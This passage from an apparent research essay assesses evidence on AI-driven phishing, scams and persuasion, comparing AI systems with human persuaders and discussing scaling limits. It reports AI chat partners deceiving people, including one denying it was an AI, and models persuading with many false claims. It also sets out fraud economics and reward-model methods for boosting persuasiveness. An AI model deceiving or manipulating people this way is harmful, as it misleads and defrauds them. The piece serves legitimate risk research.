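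This is fairly strong evidence that a better approach gets more people to respond, but weaker evidence about harm, because people lose nothing by clicking. Many of the emails offered research opportunities to students and researchers, who had good reason to be interested, so an honest email with the same offer might have drawn as many clicks.

The AI's larger advantage was its cost. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research one person and write a personal email by hand, or roughly $19 of work at the average American wage. The AI did the same work for about four cents. That is a proportionally larger fall than the one from $20 to $0.20 in the earlier example.

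Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136. In their middle case, 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, a figure borrowed from legitimate marketing. At a click rate of 54 per cent, each target is worth about $1.70. Half an hour of an expert's time at American wages costs $17, so the expert loses more than $15 per target. Using the AI, with a minute of human time per email, costs about 63 cents per target and leaves a profit of about a dollar. At Russian wages, the expert still loses about a dollar per target.

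However, this comparison is unfair to the experts. They wrote one email for their whole group, so the messages that achieved 54 per cent took a minute or two of labour per person, not half an hour. Sending everyone the same email worked for 25 people at a university but probably wouldn't for a varied list of thousands. The estimate also leaves out the work of turning a click into money. After allowing about $16,000 to build the AI system, Heiding and colleagues calculated that an attacker paying foreign wages would need around 10,000 targets to break even in the middle case. They caution that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

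In a later test, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two organisations for seniors in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

The emails to older people came from general templates, such as an offer of free coffee, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so the results aren't good evidence that older people are five times as resistant as students. The volunteers received no messages written by people, so the test can't show whether AI made any difference. Their click rate was close to the 12 per cent for ordinary spam in the earlier experiment, which may mean that personal relevance matters more than good writing.

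*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites earlier studies in which personalised phishing generally worked better than untargeted phishing. In its own experiment, participants only judged how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, because sending the attacks to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical problems.

### A week with a false friend

Long frauds depend on trust, which a single email can't test. Gressel and colleagues therefore had 22 volunteers chat by text with two partners for a week, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other an AI, but the volunteers thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

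Of the 22 volunteers, 46 per cent (ten people) installed the app for the AI and 18 per cent (four people) for the human partner. They also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007; chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Several wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and believed the denial.

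The trial is the closest test so far of AI against human swindlers, but it was an easy one for the AI. The human partners came from the lead researcher's university rather than from criminal groups, had six hours of training and did the chats as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better. The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and the rest had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial couldn't show whether an AI can hold a stranger's attention without such an agreement.

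Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over a retirement fund, and Gressel and colleagues warn that the 46 per cent figure does not predict how many people would lose money. But their results do suggest how an AI could do more harm without better arguments. Volunteers described the AI as a good listener, and it was apparently more attentive than someone chatting as part of a job. In a real scam, that attentiveness would keep more people in the conversation until a specialist took over.

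Cheap AI has not yet replaced the scammers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies, but they said trafficked workers still cost less than full automation. Even if AI did the work of 87 per cent of employees for free, and every employee cost the same, the gang's labour costs would fall only about eightfold. The number of specialists who handle the final stage would then limit how many victims the gang could take on, unless AI could do their work too.

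### AI in reported losses

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared scam operations that had payment links to sellers of AI tools with operations that had none. The linked operations took an average of $3.2 million each, and the others took $719,000, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. INTERPOL (2026) similarly describes AI-enhanced fraud as 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The Chainalysis averages differ by the same multiple, so the two figures may not be independent.

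The AI-linked operations seem to earn more because they receive more payments. They received 35.1 transfers a day, while the others received 3.89. Tom's Hardware reports daily revenue of $4,838 and $518 respectively, which gives about $138 per transfer with AI and $133 without. If these figures are right, the payments are about the same size. The calculation is rough. In Chainalysis's wider data, published by Asia Times, the average scam payment in 2025 was $2,764, up from $782 a year earlier, so the daily figures can't be simple averages of the same payments. A victim may also pay many times, so the extra transfers could come from more victims or from more money per victim.

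The data also don't show that AI caused the difference. Large, well-run gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, and they would probably have taken more money than other gangs even without them. A better comparison would follow gangs before and after they bought the tools, alongside similar gangs that never did.

In 2025 the FBI separately counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but 71 per cent of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where losses tend to be large. The difference varies by type of fraud. Investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment fraud. The average was lower with AI in romance fraud ($30,400 compared with $40,100) and tech-support fraud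 ($33,900 compared with $44,700).

These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved, and someone who never learns that an online lover was partly a program will file an ordinary romance complaint. The AI-related complaints may therefore over-represent clumsy uses of AI, such as a video that the victim later recognised as fake, and leave out the most convincing ones.

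## AI systems against expert human persuaders

In February 2019 Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, debated an IBM system called Project Debater before a live audience on whether governments should subsidise preschools. Project Debater argued in favour, and audience support for the subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent. At that point a good human speaker was more persuasive than the best machine.

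Later experiments have tested AI against human persuaders ranging from members of the public to world champions. They cover a much wider range of skill than the experiments on adverts and canvassers.

### From defeat to a draw

Language models first matched expert human persuaders in writing. Early studies compared the models' messages with those of amateurs hired online, a standard Hackenburg and Ibrahim thought too weak. They compared GPT-4's messages with those of human experts in a test on 4,955 people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as professional political consultants.

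Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for live debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, politics and a few other details. GPT-4 did not clearly beat the human opponents without those details, but when it had them, it raised by 81 per cent the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent. The same details did not make human opponents more persuasive.

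In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. With the error fixed, GPT-4 with personal details was no longer significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (p = 0.07), which weakens the apparent evidence that AI is unusually good at exploiting personal information. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which may have made it much less persuasive.

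The participants in these debates had no money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were pushing. That answer was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as the humans overall.

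People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. That fell to 62 per cent when human persuaders pushed wrong answers and to 55 per cent when Claude did. Claude, the more persuasive deceiver, therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the humans did, although people lost only quiz winnings.

Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question in the quiz. Quiz takers who had confidently seen through one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Seeing through a human persuader made no such difference. Defenders of the survival argument can fairly cite this as evidence of vigilance. But the researchers decided at random when Claude had to lie, so it often had to defend answers that people knew were wrong, and a manipulator that could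 choose when to lie would be caught less often.

Experienced debaters didn't do much better against AI than laypeople did. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. Independent raters picked the model as the winner 51.2 per cent of the time, and it ranked sixth among the 21 debaters.

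*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, even the top of that interval is less than 3 points. But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

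### A search for people who could win

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 in which they tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy and whether to raise the state pension age, and the fourth was about giving to charity. The AI persuaders were leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

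The weakest human group was a representative sample of the British public. To find better amateurs, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters picked the ten policy questions, choosing positions they expected to argue well. The best performers in every group except the representative sample could win up to £1,000.

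After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
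| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the questions 7 days ahead | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | | | | About 13.9 points |

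Coaching helped less than the table suggests. In a direct before-and-after comparison, the debaters' results improved by 1.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points in one of the published analyses and 6.0 points in another. The debaters' own results are the same in both. The smaller figure compares them with AI in all three policy experiments, where its average effect was 12.9 points. The larger figure compares them only with AI in the debaters' own experiment, where it did better. The 6.0 is the cleaner comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned those targets to a debater or an AI during the same weeks. The 4.6 draws on more AI conversations, so it says more about how AI does in general. (The 13.9 in the table is the AI average over the two experiments that involved debaters.)

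### What the human results alone would have suggested

Had the researchers tested only people, they could reasonably have concluded that a 15-minute conversation can move listeners by about 10 points at most. Individual persuaders within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Better groups were more persuasive, but the gains became smaller. Tournament winners beat the random sample by 2.5 points, debaters beat tournament winners by 1.1, and an extra day of coaching added perhaps 1.0.

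The AI moved similar listeners nearly 14 points. So whatever held the debaters to about 10, it wasn't the listeners.

This is range restriction in real data. Premise 3 of the survival argument holds that what is true within the human range of skill is also true beyond it. Here, extrapolating from the human results would have given the wrong answer about how far opinions can shift. Premise 3 is about damage rather than opinions, so it could still be true. But its defenders can no longer assume that the best human persuaders have reached the limit of what a conversation can do, at least for opinions about policy.

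No individual came close to the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, covering 275 people, some of them both before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The researchers deliberately kept these estimates cautious, because each person had only a few conversations and could have seemed exceptional by luck. They calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of beating the AI. But that calculation assumes that persuaders' effects follow a bell curve, and a sample of this size would probably miss a one-in-10,000 persuader.

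The evidence on premise 2 is more mixed. Supporting it requires evidence of persuaders who differ widely in ability but have similar effects, and the canvassers come closest. They had vastly more experience than the tournament winners and earned almost six times as much per hour, yet did no better. This would suggest that ability hardly matters if experience or pay were a good measure of it, but the canvassers had learned their trade face to face, and some of what they knew must have been useless in a text chat.

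Other comparisons count against the premise. The coached debaters moved opinion about twice as far as the random sample, and talent probably explains only part of that difference. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the top tenth average about 1.2 points above the mean, but the tournament winners were 2.5 points above the random sample. They also had practice, higher pay and the chance of a large prize, which may account for the rest of the gap. If so, studies that use unprepared amateurs underestimate how persuasive ordinary people can be when they have a reason to try.

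For estimating harm, the ratios between persuasive effects matter more than the absolute differences. The AI's effect was three times that of a random member of the public, but only about 1.7 times that of an uncoached debater. If nothing else in the harm formula changed, replacing a skilled human manipulator with one of these systems would less than double the harm.

### More words in the same time

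The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to about 92 seconds per reply and cut their messages to about 51 words.

With the restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Sentence for sentence, the AI was therefore no more persuasive than a well-prepared human expert.

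The researchers think the extra words helped because they carried more facts. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims per conversation (claim density) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect. Targets' impressions also fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed down, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

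An R² of 0.89 overstates how strong the relationship is in individual conversations, because it is based on group averages, which vary less. The restriction also changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once. Long, immediate replies might persuade partly by making the writer seem expert. A better test would keep length and speed the same and change only the number of claims.

The coached debaters don't fit the explanation perfectly. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of fewer than five. Yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made 12. Either their claims were better chosen, or they also persuaded in some way that the count doesn't capture.

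Adding more claims also brings diminishing returns. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points. In the researchers' analysis, each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so another 4.2 points would take more than 110 claims. An average adult already needs seven or eight minutes to read six messages of 294 words, about half of a typical conversation. Because reading time is limited, a persuader who relied on volume alone would soon have to improve in some other way to gain much more.

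The importance of volume may also explain why earlier studies found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at a time, and most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages of under 500 words. These designs kept AI from using what now looks like its main strength. The models were also weaker, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

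### False claims worked too

The number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded, whether or not the claims were accurate. Targets barely noticed falsehoods (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

This counts against the view that people are protected by checking what they hear against what they already know. Few people know enough about the pension age or the benefits system to notice a wrong figure. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger with less knowledgeable targets, at 7.0 points for people a quarter of the way up the knowledge scale and 5.4 for people three-quarters of the way up. So the AI's extra ability mattered more when the gap in knowledge was wider, although the difference is modest.

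The AI's advantage also depended on people's initial views. It was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the AI's position and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it. Much of that difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can move only 15 points. Even so, opponents showed no sign of becoming stubborn when facing a more capable persuader.

The false claims also blur the line between persuasion and manipulation. By Simon's definition this looks like persuasion, because the AI gave reasons that its targets were free to check. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and hardly anyone could check facts at that pace while keeping up the conversation. If enough of those claims are false, the target is deceived even if nobody told the AI to lie.

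### Is speed an advantage in the relevant sense?

A sceptic can reasonably say that these results show only that AI writes quickly and remembers a lot. On this view, the AI understands people no better than a debater does, and nothing about it suggests a mind so far above ours that we couldn't resist it. The results from the slowed-down AI are good evidence for this view.

The experiments also made human persuaders slower than they need to be. To stop them from using AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign would give its staff a library of prepared answers, and it could put three people on one conversation, with one looking up facts. Nobody in these experiments had that kind of help or tried to talk the targets into acting against their own interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still open.

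Speaking would also help the human persuaders. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and most people talk at least four times as fast. On a phone call, an AI would lose much of its lead in word count, because it would need about two minutes to say what it wrote in one message, and the listener could interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in person, but cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

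But speed is still an ability, and it matters to the target. A barrister who could instantly recall every relevant fact would have an enormous advantage in court, even if each sentence were no better than a colleague's. The AI is more skilled than the debaters when both have 14 minutes of text chat, but about equally skilled when both use the same number of words. The first comparison matters more for judging the danger, because a swindler's AI would have no word limit.

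Capability advantage, however, compares the AI with its target, not with the debaters. A target needs time to think about a claim and remember what she knows about it. She has that time when a debater makes a claim every three minutes, but not when an AI makes eight times as many. The volume of claims therefore increases the AI's advantage over her where her defences depend on keeping up. She can reduce that advantage by pausing to think or look something up, which is easier with a chatbot than with a person on the doorstep.

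The AI's lead came from volume, so we can infer little from this result about how much far more capable systems would gain from understanding people better. If the AI had won because it understood people better, we might expect further improvements in its understanding to bring further gains. The result is also weak evidence for premise 4, which holds that AI differs from human manipulators only in skill, because no human can produce 300 relevant words in a second, let alone in thousands of conversations at once.

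### Giving away a pound

The charity experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extends to changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave after talking to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

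Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 percentage points more of their bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave 17.2 points more. The AI therefore raised nearly three times as much extra money as professionals working on a cause they knew well. AI's relative advantage was smaller in the three policy experiments, where its effect on opinions was a little under twice that of the canvassers.

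This result was not guaranteed. In earlier research that the study cites, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act, and those packed with information did less to produce political action. In the charity experiment, targets also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy, on how enjoyable it was to talk to, and on tactics it had no instructions to use, such as getting people to plan exactly how they would give. Speed may therefore not have been the AI's only advantage, although the researchers didn't test a slowed-down version in this experiment.

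The stakes were tiny, however. The AI's 17.2 points come to about 17 pence per person, out of money people had only just received. Most people would be glad to give a little to a children's charity, so the AI was asking for something they already approved of. Someone asked for £20,000 has a strong reason to stop and ask a relative, so we can't tell from this result whether the AI would also be nearly three times as good as a human at getting someone to empty a savings account.

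### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for another survey, typically five to ten months after the conversation for the policy experiments. The average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

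So about 15 per cent of the AI's effect lasted, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', and the AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments and some people don't answer a survey sent months later. The overall result is still fairly clear, and it supports the sceptics. Most people drifted back towards their old opinions on their own, presumably because they forgot the facts or heard the other side.

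How reassuring this is depends on the kind of harm. A government that wanted to change what a country believes would have to keep persuading people, and its opponents would have time to respond. A swindler needs the victim to believe him only until he has the money, and the loss remains after the belief fades. An effect that lasts a week is also long enough to affect a vote, if the conversation happens in the last few days of a campaign. A chatbot that someone uses every day can also repeat its message, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that repetition.

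### Strangers who were paid to stay

The human persuaders were strangers to their targets, so they lacked an advantage that people often have in ordinary life, where the most persuasive person is likely to be a spouse, a friend or a doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the target already knows and trusts. Swindlers usually start out as strangers too, so the comparison is fairer for fraud than for persuasion within a family.

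The targets could end the conversation after the second turn, but they were earning about £12 an hour and had little reason to leave early. Such readers suit the AI's main strength, which was writing long messages full of facts. People who received a 294-word reply from an unknown sender on their phones might stop reading almost immediately, so the length could make the AI less persuasive. A capable system could learn to write shorter messages to these people, but in these experiments shorter messages made the AI only as persuasive as the debaters.

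Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both accept that AI wins under these conditions but doubt that its advantage extends to ordinary life. The debaters were champions at winning arguments under formal rules, a narrower talent than the one Linch sees in Bill Clinton. No controlled study has yet compared an AI with a person who has a proven ability to win people's devotion.

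## Whether persuasion levels off as AI models improve

Human persuaders differ too little in skill to show what happens far above the human range. AI models allow a better test because the largest are thousands of times the size of the smallest, and researchers can give both the same task and the same kind of audience. If persuasion stopped rising as models grew, that would be good evidence that what holds within the human range of skill also holds beyond it. A manipulator who can't change minds any further would have to do any extra damage in some other way.

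### A ceiling for single messages

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college (*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*). The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion parameters each because their makers keep the sizes secret. Nearly 26,000 Americans then gave their opinions, most of them after reading one of the arguments.

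A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Bigger models did better, along a logarithmic curve:

effect ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 38 billion)

On this curve, every tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore adds as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion, which costs far more. A model with only 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

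The researchers also scored each message for task completion, meaning whether it was in readable English, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 out of 3 or less were not persuasive. Once the analysis adjusted for task completion, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The main reason bigger models were more persuasive seems to be that the smallest ones wrote nonsense or strayed off topic. The biggest models already had full marks, so they seemed to have little room to improve, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points. They added that a model trained specifically to persuade might exceed it, and that their explanation for the effect of size was tentative because they had not randomly assigned the models' sizes or scores.

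But a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. By the formula above, a model with about 5 trillion parameters would reach 12 points, and a larger one would pass it. Predicting a ceiling requires either the argument about task completion or a different curve. The published version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several curves. An S-shaped curve that flattens at the top fit best. It implied that a model ten times larger than the biggest in the study would gain less than 1 point, and one a hundred times larger about 1.25 points. The logarithmic formula gives 2.9 and 5.8 points for the same increases. Yet the two curves predicted the result of a model left out of the fitting almost equally well, with average errors of 1.40 and 1.47.

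### What makes AI more persuasive in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of single messages. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement with a political statement, and most then talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

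The researchers measured scale as the amount of computation used in training, which was more than ten thousand times greater for the largest models than for the smallest. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). A straight line on the logarithmic scale fit the results about as well as a curve that was free to bend, so there was no clear sign of levelling off.

Other changes, such as post-training, often affected persuasion more than scale did. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it further on selected examples or ratings to shape how it behaves, for instance as a polite assistant. Post-training takes far less computation than the first stage but can greatly change how persuasive the model is.

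| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) |
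| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The reward model in the table is a second AI system that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much computation to train. Someone with a modest budget could therefore make a chatbot as persuasive as a much bigger model. The method helped the leading commercial models less, possibly because their draft replies were too alike.

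Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Instructions based on the doorstep method that worked in Miami were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personalisation never added more than 1 point, although the researchers gave some models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender and politics.

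Factual claims persuaded people even though many were wrong. The models' claims were 81 per cent accurate overall, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell to 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also about 13 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that tries to produce as many facts as possible runs out of true ones.

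The researchers then looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation. Conversations with these combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Based on the trend line for scale, achieving the same 6.5-point gain through scale alone would take about 12,000 times more computation. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in the conversations with these combinations were inaccurate.

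### How conversation passed the ceiling

By 2025, AI had already exceeded the predicted 12 points. Leading models exceeded that figure again in the contest with elite debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 13.9 points.

The prediction was about single messages, though, and it has held up for those. In the *Levers* experiments, some people read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5, which puts the messages at roughly 7 points for both models. GPT-4.5 was probably several times larger than GPT-4o, yet its messages still fell well short of 12 points.

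The plateau therefore came from the format. A writer with 200 words can make only a few points and can't respond to a reader's objections. A conversation removes both limits, which gives far more scope to an AI that can produce dozens of claims. The conversations were both longer and interactive, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. A fair test would compare a conversation with an essay that makes the same number of claims.

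Not every study finds an advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its studies were much smaller than the *Levers* experiments, so they could have missed a difference of 3 points. The advantage may also depend on the topic and on how the conversation goes.

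The failed ceiling on AI persuasion is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from human manipulators. Researchers had good data on 24 models and a sensible explanation for the levelling off, but within about a year a change of format made the limit irrelevant. People's experience of human manipulators also comes from particular formats, such as adverts, phone calls and chats with strangers. A limit that appears in all of them could still depend on something they have in common.

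### Three things that look like a limit

Results can level off because scores reach the top of the measuring scale, because the task is too easy to separate good persuaders from mediocre ones, or because people can't be persuaded any further. Only the last explanation supports the survival argument, and each produces a different pattern in the data.

If persuasion appears to level off only because the rating scale stops at 100, final ratings should bunch up near 100, and better persuaders should lose their lead among people who already agree but keep it among opponents. The *Levers* results partly fit this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average conversation moved initial opponents by 15.2 points, while the most persuasive combinations moved them by 26.5. That lead of 11.3 points among opponents compares with 6.5 points among everyone, so an average over the whole audience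 understates how much better persuaders can move opponents.

Opponents still had plenty of room to move on the scale. A person who starts at 20 and moves 26.5 points has covered only a third of the remaining distance. Of the people in these experiments, opponents of a policy also most resemble someone who doesn't want to do what a swindler asks, although they lose nothing by changing their opinion.

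A task that is too easy produces similar scores for everyone above a low standard. A chess grandmaster and a bright ten-year-old will both draw every game of noughts and crosses, for example. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), AI models tried to persuade other AI models. When the target had no view of its own, the strongest persuader succeeded in 84 per cent of conversations and the weakest in 77 per cent. The persuader's ability mattered much more when it had to change a view the target already held. If the test had included only targets without opinions, persuasion would have seemed to level off at around 80 per cent.

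Greater capability may add little to a model's persuasiveness when the task is to write 200 words on a familiar policy. Once a model can clearly state the three or four best-known arguments, a much more capable model has little room to do better.

To show a real limit, an experiment would need a task that still separates weak persuaders from strong ones. On that task, the strongest persuaders would all get the same results, even against opponents whose views could still shift a lot, and more time or better information would not help them. No experiment has yet shown this pattern in conversations with people. The closest result comes from models that companies had post-trained themselves, where a tenfold increase in scale added only 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. This might be the start of a plateau, but it might equally reflect differences in how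 companies train their models, because the gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had all trained in the same way.

### Three curves through the same points

A simple example can show how much the known results could tell us about a far more capable persuader. Suppose four human persuaders have abilities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale, and move opinion by 4.9, 6.5, 8.1 and 9.7 points. The abilities are invented, but the effects cover about the same range as those of the random members of the public and the coached debaters, and they rise by 1.59 points per tenfold step, as in the *Levers* experiments.

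Let *x* be the number of tenfold steps above the best human. Three quite different curves fit the four results:

- logarithmic: 9.7 + 1.59*x*
- saturating: 12 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 − 0.6*x*))
- threshold: 9.7 + 1.59*x* + 30 ÷ (1 + e^(8 − 4*x*))

The saturating curve approaches 12 points and never passes it. The threshold curve follows the logarithmic one until ability is well beyond the human range and then jumps by about 30 points.

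| Ability | Logarithmic | Saturating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 (best human) | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| 100,000 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 27.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 43.9 |

Within the human range, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points. The estimates for the groups of human persuaders had margins of error of 1.4 to 2 points, so no realistic experiment on people could tell the curves apart. A thousandfold increase beyond the best human adds 1.9 points on the saturating curve, 4.8 on the logarithmic curve and 34 on the threshold curve.

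The logarithmic curve is fairly good news for defenders of the survival argument. A thousandfold scale-up would be extremely expensive, and the resulting gain of 4.8 points would make the persuader only about 50% more effective. If harm rose in proportion to the effect and nothing else in the harm formula changed, harm would also rise by about 50%.

The AI result of 13.9 points rules out the saturating curve's ceiling of 12 for conversations, which would have been even better news. A higher ceiling is still possible. A saturating curve with a limit of 20 points fits the four human results even more closely than the one in the table, and it stays within 0.3 points of the logarithmic curve up to an ability of 1,000,000. A real limit could therefore exist and go undetected for a long time.

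The 2024 study found something like the threshold curve at the low end of the capability range. Models with low task-completion scores persuaded nobody, and the effect rose steeply once models could write coherent messages for the right side. Results from only the weakest models would have shown a flat line at zero. There might be another threshold at higher capability, for example when models become able to judge when a person is ready to act. Nobody has found one so far, and the size of the jump in the example is a guess.

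### Size is a poor stand-in for capability

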